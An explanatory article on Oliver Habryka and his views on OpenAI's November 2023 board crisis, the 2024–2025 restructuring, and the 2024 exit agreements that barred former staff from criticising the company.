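# Oliver Habryka on OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and 2024 non-disparagement agreements

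## Who Oliver Habryka is and what happened at OpenAI

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, best known for LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. He is an outside critic of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within a week. In May 2024, reporters revealed that the company had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, in which they promised not to criticise it. Habryka, who commented on both events, was already suspicious of AI companies and had a history of keeping quiet and later regretting it.

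Habryka has run LessWrong since 2017, and in October 2021 he announced that its team had become Lightcone Infrastructure. Before that he worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity central to the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. He ran the movement's first EA Global conference and wrote the software behind its main forum. The title of his November 2024 appeal for donations, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, echoes the slogan OpenAI's staff posted in support of Altman a year earlier. In the appeal, he claimed that LessWrong's ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He presented this influence to donors as an achievement, but it is also part of what troubles him.

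His other public role is in grantmaking. For about five years he spent 10% to 20% of his time as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks to humanity's future. Lightcone also helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund build software that lets many evaluators and donors divide a pool of money, and by late 2024 that system had distributed over $100 million. In 2026 he launched *Lightcone Commons*, which recruits evaluators to advise wealthy donors. It charges a 3% fee and planned about $20 million in grants for its first round. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* he wrote that he has helped distribute more than $150 million in total.

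### How OpenAI worked before 2025

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, said they wanted to benefit everyone by building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. Donations did not cover the cost of computing, so in 2019 the charity set up a subsidiary that could take investment. The subsidiary was "capped-profit": first-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Anything above the caps would go to the charity.

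OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board's duty was to the charity's mission, not to investors' returns. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no board seat. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

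OpenAI paid employees partly in profit participation units (PPUs), its substitute for stock, which gave them a contractual right to a share of the company's profits. Until those profits arrived, holders could turn units into cash mainly through tender offers, in which OpenAI arranged for current and former staff to sell their units to investors. Employees who left with most of their wealth in PPUs therefore still depended on the company's cooperation, and that dependence gave the exit agreements their force.

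The main events were these:

- **17 November 2023:** The board fires Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.
- **21 November 2023:** OpenAI announces a deal for Altman's return; three of the four directors who removed him leave the board.
- **Mid-May 2024:** Sutskever and Jan Leike, leaders of the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, resign.
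- **17 May 2024:** Kelsey Piper reports in Vox on the agreements that kept former staff from criticising OpenAI.
- **December 2024:** OpenAI publishes a plan to make its business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI completes a revised version of the restructuring.
- **2026:** Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its charitable origins, *Musk v. Altman*, goes to trial.

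### What he already thought of the AI companies

Well before the board acted, Habryka had been arguing that OpenAI's products were speeding up a race he wanted to slow down. His argument focused on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI had done much to develop it. One of them, Paul Christiano, assessed its effects in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka commented below it that his best guess was that ChatGPT alone had an effect equivalent to investing on the order of $10 billion in AI capabilities, because it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

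He credited most of that to RLHF, which he took to be the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. He also argued that nobody else was about to do the same thing, since no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he left out because so many of its people came from OpenAI. He put the gap between the two releases at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years (June 2020 to November 2022). If anything, the longer gap helps his argument, because a step looks less inevitable the longer rivals go without taking it.

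The weak point is the claim that RLHF was the only difference. A commenter in the thread argued that OpenAI's RLHF models were only modestly better than versions it had tuned by ordinary supervised learning, in which a model imitates good examples, and that a chatbot trained on good dialogues would have had much the same effect. Habryka defended his figure by crediting RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, and ChatGPT with between 8% and 20% of the product-driven variation in yearly AI investment. Both estimates are guesses, and his figure depends on both. It is much easier to accept that ChatGPT, however OpenAI trained it, brought forward a great deal of investment and competition, which is what matters for his view of OpenAI.

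OpenAI's answer to the wider charge, which Altman gave in early 2023, was that releasing steadily stronger systems gives people and governments time to understand them, adapt and regulate. Habryka partly agreed in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue with Olivia Jimenez, who worked on AI policy in Washington. It appeared on LessWrong shortly before the board fired Altman. He preferred to think that public warnings about extinction had finally moved policy in 2023, and that people in his circles could have issued them at least a year earlier. But he allowed that the warnings' effect might have depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that before them officials would have laughed at anyone who raised the subject. If so, the releases he deplored also made officials willing to listen to such warnings.

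The same worry about acceleration was part of why Habryka decided to close the Lightcone Offices in March 2023. Lightcone had opened them in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on threats to humanity's survival. They cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors, and about 500 to 600 people used them. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace published the internal messages explaining their reasons. Habryka wrote that he had built the offices on an assumption he no longer trusted, that the effective altruism and AI safety communities were roughly on track and that helping them grow was therefore good for the world. These communities had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought he would feel better about a world without any of the three, though he called himself quite uncertain. In a message from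 October 2022, he had written that the community should probably try to delay AI development, even if that meant conflict with the companies.

He was just as critical of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. As he understood its plan, the company would do enough capabilities research to gain influence and then behave more carefully than its rivals. He did not think the plan was doomed, but it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he said he could only marginally distinguish their moral character from that of the people who had run FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had just collapsed in fraud. He was admitting how little he knew about them more than accusing them. He also offered a less flattering explanation for his pessimism. He said the field was becoming more professional and more centred on machine-learning skill, which left him feeling alienated and a little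 threatened, and that people in that position are good at inventing reasons to prefer the old ways.

One complaint on Habryka's list was that influential people had been asking him to delete LessWrong posts and comments, or threaten their authors, over subjects that included OpenAI's apparent lack of seriousness about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He later discussed a request of this kind in a dialogue with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. Alfour had wanted him to remove comments under a post by Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, including one that rewrote the post as if a cigarette maker's friend had written it. Alfour thought it unfair to let people come to a forum and meet insults that would have kept them away had they known, and he had suspected that Habryka allowed snark when OpenAI was the target. Habryka replied that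 the tobacco comparison was real criticism, that Hilton himself had not wanted the comments removed, and that he would rather people make a point clumsily than not at all. By the end, Alfour accepted that Habryka's rule applied generally and not just to OpenAI.

### Leverage, FTX and the cost of keeping quiet

Habryka's feelings about secrecy predate the events at OpenAI. In October 2021 he wrote that from 2015 to 2017 he had many bad experiences with Leverage Research, a Bay Area group whose members did intensive psychological work on one another, and that he had never written them up. He said this was partly because of legal threats and non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts to keep certain information secret. He attributed these to both Leverage and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neither organization had directed them at him, but they affected enough people around him that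 he feared he could cause someone serious legal trouble by repeating something he had heard.

Habryka had also made confidentiality promises, wished he had not, and was wondering whether to break the implicit ones. He gave his account without supporting documents. He apologised for not giving specifics when he accused Leverage of deception, and told readers not to take comments like his at face value until they had heard something more concrete.

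FTX troubled him more. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading donor to effective altruism, and Habryka had thought him untrustworthy before the collapse of November 2022 but did not share his concerns widely. In September 2023 he called this one of the worst mistakes of his career and said that intimidation had played a part. He was defending Pace's decision to publish an investigation of Nonlinear, another organisation in the same circles, without the week's delay it had requested. Nonlinear said it could prove many of the claims false, and a week seems a small request. Habryka replied that sources faced retaliation in the meantime, that the delay would take about 40 hours of work, and that a series of such reasonable-sounding requests stops most people from publishing at all. He granted that false accusations do damage, but proposed that the accused publish their own evidence afterwards.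 This works only if people who read the accusations also read the response.

With Jimenez he applied the lesson to politics. He objected to people who recruited allies into government posts while asking them to hide the connection, though not to policy staff who found it hard to explain extinction risk to every audience. After FTX, he told this network, "you really lost your conspiracy license". Jimenez countered that some of the stigma attached to effective altruism was undeserved, that reporters could be hostile, and that she had heard of a congressional office taking someone less seriously for mentioning extinction. Habryka accepted concealment when disclosure would bring a plainly unreasonable response, as it would for dissidents under a dictatorship, but thought Washington fell well short of that. He feared that officials who discovered a hidden network would turn on everyone in it.

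When Jimenez asked Habryka whether he would write the open account of that network himself, Habryka said he had probably agreed to too much confidentiality to do it. So he has made such promises himself, and his objection is narrower than a rejection of all secrecy. By the end of 2024, Habryka's LessWrong profile carried a canary statement, a public declaration that a person is under no secret agreement. Its removal would hint that such an agreement may now exist. He still states there that he has signed no contract whose existence he cannot mention, which leaves room for confidentiality agreements he can acknowledge.

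### Money and personal ties

Lightcone's three big funders in its early years were the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each had a link to an AI company. FTX had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had led Anthropic's first large funding round. After FTX collapsed, Lightcone returned about half of its FTX money and spent the equivalent of another 15% on lawyers. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes two grants worth $2.96 million, of which $370,000 was an "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong. By late 2024 Habryka expected no more money from Open Philanthropy. He still relied on Tallinn, who had also helped to pay the settlement with FTX's estate.

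His personal ties are mostly with people who have left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former OpenAI researchers, have donated to Lightcone or urged others to, as has Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days during the 2023 crisis. Lightcone also built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's team published in April 2025, for about $100,000. Habryka says the work cost more than that. These ties did not make him a natural ally of the directors who fired Altman. Toner and McCauley both had links to effective altruism, and Habryka has since written that his best guess is that the movement as a whole is doing a lot of harm.

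His interests are more mixed with Anthropic. In late 2025 he wrote that he would not be surprised if the company's employees were trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026. He wanted Lightcone to help direct money on that scale, but conceded that its "relatively adversarial stance toward the labs" made it an awkward choice.

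## Whether OpenAI's nonprofit board could control the company

Habryka wrote little under his own name about the firing of Sam Altman. No comment known to be his shows whether he thought the directors were right to act, what he made of their silence, or what he concluded about Altman. His clearest remark came in a discussion of Open Philanthropy, where he wrote that the firing had ruined its relationship with OpenAI, so the foundation no longer minded people criticising the company. He thought it had been much more sensitive to such criticism before. He warned that he was speculating about motives people had reason to hide, but he was confident of the broad trend.

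A year after Sam Altman's firing, Habryka compiled the founders' emails about who should control OpenAI. The nonprofit's board formally controlled the company, but three of the four directors who fired Altman agreed within a week to give up their seats.

### How the directors lost

Trouble on the board had been building for months. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements. In October, Helen Toner co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot until after ChatGPT's release. Altman then approached other directors one by one about replacing her. A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI Facts from a Weekend* followed the press coverage of this dispute for months. The New York Times reported that Altman had falsely claimed that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner removed. A person familiar with Altman's side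 told The New Yorker that he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate anyone.

LessWrong readers disagreed about whether Altman had grounds to object to the paper. One argued that directors should raise criticisms privately and resign before making them public, so Altman was only enforcing an ordinary rule. Someone at Lightcone replied that Lightcone tolerates public criticism from its own people, as many organisations do. Another reader added that a director who resigns over a charity's mission leaves the charity to drift further from it. That seems right for OpenAI's board, whose main duty was to its mission. Even if directors should resign before criticising publicly, that would justify asking Toner to leave, but not misreporting what her colleagues thought.

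Altman and Greg Brockman held two of the six votes, so removing Altman took all four of the others, including Ilya Sutskever's. Some readers asked why the four directors were in such a hurry, when they could have first filled the empty seats with allies or put their complaints to Altman at a meeting. The usual answer is that Sutskever might have changed his mind, and that Altman was much more persuasive than they were. Sutskever did change sides within three days. But this also means the directors had reason to think their majority was fragile and still acted without a plan for losing it.

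The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November and removed Brockman as chairman. The announcement, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (Larks, 2023), named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive but gave no example of Altman's lack of candour. Brockman quit the same day. In a 2026 interview with Farnam Street, he described meeting at Altman's house the next morning to design a backup company called Phoenix.

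After the board hired Emmett Shear as a second interim chief executive, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there, a better option than a new start-up. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. The threat was believable because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

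The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale would fall through if the company fell apart. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, said in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that of course the employees wanted Altman back, because they all had an interest in the for-profit business. OpenAI later told California's attorney general that the employees had supported Altman out of commitment to the mission. Former staff disputed this in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, citing financial incentives and distrust inside the company.

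The letter doesn't show why employees signed it. Those who thought OpenAI's work would collapse without Altman had reason to sign, as did those who wanted to sell units. Colleagues could also see who had signed, and Toner has said that people were afraid of going against Altman. Whatever the signatories' reasons, the directors could not make them stay. The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but without staff they would have controlled very little.

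### Whether they were right to act

Toner has always presented the dismissal as a matter of oversight. When she resigned from the board, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision was about the board's "ability to effectively supervise the company", and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, agrees that the dismissal was right. He argues in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* that a company this powerful cannot have a chief executive who deceives the people meant to supervise him.

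O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, reported that Brockman and Altman were "shocked and saddened" by what the board had done. The technology journalist Kara Swisher, whom Marcus was answering, called it "a clod of a board". On this view, the directors risked a company worth tens of billions of dollars over complaints they would not describe. Nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave, so the risk was real.

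Other people thought the directors had good reasons for the dismissal but handled it terribly. Commenters under *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the board had not explained itself to anyone. Even Shear, whom the board had chosen to run the company, threatened to resign unless the directors told him why they had fired Altman. A LessWrong commenter argued that opinion moved towards the board every time a plausible explanation leaked, so almost any detail would have helped. The directors reportedly cited legal reasons for saying nothing. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought they had made the wrong choice, though not an unreasonable one, and that they had owed the staff a convincing explanation either way.

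Toner gave a fuller account on a podcast in May 2024. The headline of Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, featured her most quotable complaint, that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. That is one of her weaker points, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT quietly as a research preview and few people expected it to become so popular. Her more serious claims are that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about safety procedures and lied to other directors to get her removed. He had also not told the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, while presenting himself as a director without a financial interest. He said that the arrangement had saved paperwork and that he had forgotten to transfer the fund.

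Toner also said that two executives had come to the board in October 2023 with screenshots and documents, had described "psychological abuse", and had since tried to back away from their statements. She did not publish the documents. But *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes a specific case behind one of her complaints about safety. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety panel OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

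Sutskever's testimony in Musk's lawsuit, which became public in late 2025, supports her account but also weakens it a little. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who in 2023 sat on the board of the charity that handled Lightcone's finances, discussed the testimony in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*. Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". The distrust therefore predated the quarrel over Toner's seat, though the quarrel may have affected when the board acted. Much of the memo rested on screenshots and stories from Murati that Sutskever had not checked with the other people involved, so he and Murati are not fully independent witnesses. Sutskever also said that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

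OpenAI's new board had meanwhile hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that they had acted too fast, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer. OpenAI presented the summary as a vindication and put Altman back on the board.

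The lawyers who reviewed the firing did not conclude that Altman had been candid, and OpenAI never released their full report. A commenter under *OpenAI Facts from a Weekend* objected that the review covered only the events of the firing, not Altman's wider conduct. When Toner spoke out, the new chairman, Bret Taylor, did not dispute her specific claims. He replied that safety concerns had not driven the firing, which she had already said, and that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. He and another new director, Larry Summers, also wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming, but Altman had good reason to be careful with a new board after the previous one had fired him.

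The records that came out in 2026 add detail but don't resolve the dispute. Willison, a software developer and blogger, reproduced a trial exhibit, an email Altman sent to the board on 1 October 2022. Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before a rival did, partly to make it harder for new competitors to get funding. So two months before ChatGPT appeared, he was telling the directors quite frankly about at least some of his commercial plans. In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, former insiders and board-level figures called him deceptive and manipulative. Many of them had already fallen out with him, which may have biased them but would also be expected if their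 accusations were true.

On this evidence, the directors had adequate grounds to dismiss Altman, and the accusation that they acted on a whim is unconvincing. Brockman's side has a stronger case about how they did it, since WilmerHale's lawyers and Sutskever, who had little else in common, both thought the board had rushed.

### The emails Habryka compiled

Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He claimed they had persuaded him to fund a charity and then turned it into a business for private gain. His lawyers filed many of the founders' emails with the court. Habryka thought the emails were valuable but could not find an easy-to-follow version, so in November 2024 he posted "OpenAI Email Archives" on LessWrong. It puts messages between Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman in order, and he later added emails OpenAI had published in its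 defence in March and December 2024.

Habryka had used AI to transcribe and assemble the emails, and he warned that this might have introduced errors and that readers should check the court documents before quoting anything. One reader was angry that he had left the checking to others. Habryka replied that he had first copied the text by hand and with character-recognition software, which had produced at least as many mistakes. He then compared every email with the original and found that the AI had corrected one typo in a message from Altman and left out one email from a tangled thread. After that, he told people they could quote the archive, except on details such as who had been copied in.

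A different reader noticed that a few words in one of Sutskever's emails differ between the court exhibit and the copy on OpenAI's website. The difference is small and has nothing to do with AI, but it was easier to spot once someone had put the texts in one place.

In early emails, Altman planned for a board separate from management. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that people probably could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. A month later he proposed that a foundation should own the technology and that five people should decide how to use it for the good of the world: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. He added that whoever ran the research team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". By 2023 Altman was running the company and sitting on the board that supervised him. Many chief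 executives sit on their own boards, and a suggestion made before OpenAI existed bound nobody, but Altman himself had recognized the problem with this arrangement in 2015.

By September 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company and arguing about who would lead it. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. In the same email they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Six years later Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, and Brockman resigned in protest.

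In the lawsuit, Musk can cite the archived emails' promises of a charity working for everyone, while OpenAI can cite those from 2017, when Musk was open to a for-profit company and wanted to control it. The emails are only background to the events of 2023, but they show that people worried about Altman's candour and ambition before the later directors did.

### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

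Investors pressed for a more ordinary company after a board that owed them nothing dismissed the chief executive they were backing. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, which would run and control its operations. The charity would no longer be in charge, but it would hold shares in the corporation and spend the proceeds on causes such as health, education and science.

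OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had once imagined, and that investors putting in that much wanted conventional shares. Opponents thought the charity's control was worth more than the shares it would get. Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* reports that dozens of California nonprofits asked the state's attorney general in January 2025 to investigate, because they feared that billions of dollars in charitable assets would pass into private hands. A group of former employees filed a brief in Musk's case. One of them, Todor Markov, who had by then joined OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told Obsolete that the commission OpenAI had set up to advise on its charitable work did not address the fundamental question of whether the nonprofit would keep legal control.

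In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of the public benefit corporation it still planned to create. *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* (2025) quotes the company as saying it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The post treats this as a near-admission that the original plan was illegal. OpenAI's statement doesn't go that far, but the two attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the plan, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid that.

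Under the final terms, set in October 2025, the charity was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new corporation, a stake then worth some $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The new terms removed the caps on investors' returns, so the charity lost its claim to everything above them.

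Most of the argument about money is over how much that claim on future profits was worth. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, puts the charity's loss at more than $250 billion, on the view that most of OpenAI's future profits had belonged to it. If the company was worth $500 billion, a loss that size implies that the Foundation should have received at least three quarters of the shares. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that Anthropic and Patagonia have the same kind of corporate structure and that OpenAI's nonprofit was now worth nearly as much as all of Anthropic. The comparison with Anthropic's structure does not answer the objection, because Anthropic never had a charity with a claim on its profits to buy out.

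A better defence of OpenAI is that the charity's old claim would have paid out only if the company became enormously profitable, while shares have value now and the Foundation can spend from them. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI. Mowshowitz welcomed the health spending but said it was not the mission. A LessWrong reader of his post disagreed, arguing that curing disease is one of the main ways advanced AI is supposed to benefit everyone. Still, the $250 billion figure estimates a share of profits that nobody can yet measure, and it could be far too high or too low. It is safer to say that the charity gave up most of what it would have received if AI makes OpenAI's owners richer than any company has ever been, which is the outcome OpenAI was founded to prepare for.

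Habryka has said little in public about these terms. Musk tried to stop the conversion, but in March 2025 the judge declined to block it before trial and offered him an early trial date. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in 2026. His case depended on what the founders had promised him and whether he had sued in time, so the outcome would not establish whether the charity got a fair price or whether the directors had been right about Altman.

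The Foundation can still appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Critics quoted in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* doubted that these powers would have much effect. No court has held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its public purpose, and the right to sue over such neglect belongs mainly to shareholders. When the deal closed, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so overruling the company would mean overruling themselves. If they dismissed a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep, the staff could threaten to leave, as they did in 2023.

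## The agreements that kept former OpenAI staff silent

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in the first half of 2024, and at first hardly any of them explained why. William Saunders of the Superalignment team resigned in February and answered "no comment" when a LessWrong reader asked him why. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, had left by mid-April. That month OpenAI also fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Sutskever and Leike resigned on 14 May, the day after the company unveiled GPT-4o.

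Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike announced his departure in two words. Commenters under *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a LessWrong post that tracked the news, had little information beyond the dates. Some noticed that almost exactly six months had passed since Altman's firing and suspected a notice period. One speculated that OpenAI had timed the GPT-4o launch to draw attention away from the resignations.

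Habryka's only known contribution to the discussion of the departures was to question the competence and integrity of Cade Metz, the New York Times reporter covering the story. Metz had earlier revealed the real name of Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with LessWrong's readers. Habryka acknowledged that it wasn't obvious how this applied to the article on the resignations. None of his known comments explain why he thought Sutskever and Leike had left.

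### Leike's reasons and the promised computing power

Leike gave his reasons on 17 May. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and he thought "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to spend far more effort preparing for its next models. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. Altman replied that Leike was right and there was much more to do. In a longer statement, he and Brockman defended OpenAI's record and said they would accept later releases if safety work required them, but did not mention his team's trouble getting computing power.

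That omission mattered because when OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. A member of the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of this. Fortune (2024) also reported that the company had not provided what it promised.

One LessWrong reader wondered why anyone had thought the pledge was large, since it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and AI companies' computing power was growing so fast that this might be a small amount by 2027. Another replied that OpenAI had been very short of computing power in 2023, so giving up even that much would have been hard. The four-year term also gives OpenAI a technical defence, since after ten months it could still have supplied most of the total later. But OpenAI dissolved the team in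 May 2024, which makes it hard to believe that it would have supplied the rest.

Readers also disagreed about whether the promise had ever been sincere. One called the whole project "safety-washing", a show of concern to protect the company's image. Another thought the safety staff had really wanted it and Altman's side had agreed to it or tolerated it. This reader argued that a company interested only in publicity would have spent its money on marketing and lobbying, not on publishing niche research on AI policy and governance. The first reader answered that the distinction hardly matters if the people who didn't care could drive out the people who did. But it does seem to matter, because if OpenAI contained real factions, the outcome could have been different had the board won in November.

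### What departing staff had to sign

On the day Leike explained his resignation, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox why so many other former employees had not explained theirs. OpenAI's agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and Piper wrote, in a passage Willison quoted, that "even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it".

The paperwork for new employees included a line giving anyone who left 60 days to sign "a general release of claims". If they didn't sign, OpenAI would cancel their vested PPUs, the profit units they had already earned. In a general release, a departing employee ordinarily gives up legal claims against the employer, and employees could assume the line meant only that. Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had paid it much attention.

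They saw the release itself only when they left. The 2024 version (OpenAI, 2024) contains the usual waiver of claims, including claims about discrimination, unpaid wages and retaliation against whistleblowers. But it also has the employee promise not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise has no end date and covers criticism based entirely on public information.

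Another clause requires the employee to keep the release's terms secret "now and forever". The employee may share them with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but is liable if any of these people passes them on. An employee who breaks the agreement owes OpenAI damages and may have to return the units. In exchange for signing, the employee keeps the units that had already vested.

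The release lets employees give information to government agencies, take part in investigations and exercise rights under labour law that no contract can remove. A former employee could therefore report a crime to the authorities, but the release barred them from telling the public that OpenAI was careless, which is what most of the safety researchers would have wanted to say.

OpenAI also rushed departing employees. Vox found two cases in which the exit documents expired after seven days, although the original terms allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative repeated the deadline. Another who asked for two more weeks was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious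 and unusual".

One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not sell them in future tender offers unless he signed. This threat was much safer for OpenAI because it could truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's units, even though their owner had no way to sell them.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

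Kokotajlo did not sign. He wrote on LessWrong that the units he was giving up had probably been at least 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later reported that the units were worth about $1.7 million, which implies a family net worth of about $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. He told readers that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, but wasn't yet sure what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention.

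Habryka asked him how much he had given up and said he might try to raise money to replace a substantial part of it, to set a precedent for others. A reader suggested paying for legal action against OpenAI instead, because a ruling could free every former employee at once, while reimbursing people one by one would let OpenAI keep what it had taken. Habryka agreed that a legal defence was "a marginally better use of funds", though he guessed that both were worth paying for. He admitted that he hadn't known at first how "shady" some of the contracts were, and he offered to post any clear opportunity to donate.

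Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it, and a commenter asked what others thought, given that he could have donated the money. One reader thought it had clearly been worth it, because anyone who signs a non-disclosure agreement with a major AI company, and especially a non-disparagement agreement, should probably not lead an AI safety organisation or work on policy. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, strongly disagreed about non-disclosure agreements. He had signed at least three with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and they left him free to discuss anything he learned elsewhere. He agreed about secret non-disparagement agreements, which he thought should disqualify people from jobs where others might read their silence as approval.

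The reader who had defended the sacrifice then narrowed the claim, but added that people who have signed a confidentiality agreement often don't know exactly what it covers, and so say almost nothing about the company. Shlegeris's distinction is still right, because an AI company has real secrets to protect, while a promise never to criticise it protects only its reputation.

### What Altman knew

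On 18 May Altman apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

Four days later Vox published documents that the executives had signed. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman had signed the April 2023 papers for the company that held employees' units. Those papers contained the 60-day rule and gave OpenAI full discretion over who could sell in tender offers. Vox asked how the clauses had got there without Altman's knowledge, and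 OpenAI did not directly answer.

Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents to suggest that Altman did know about the threat to equity. His signature doesn't quite prove that, because chief executives sign long documents that their lawyers have written. The evidence against Kwon is stronger, because his letter was short and stated the threat outright. Altman apologised for the threat to equity, but he did not deny knowing that departing staff were promising not to criticise OpenAI. If he knew that, he must have wondered why almost all of them agreed to it without getting anything in return.

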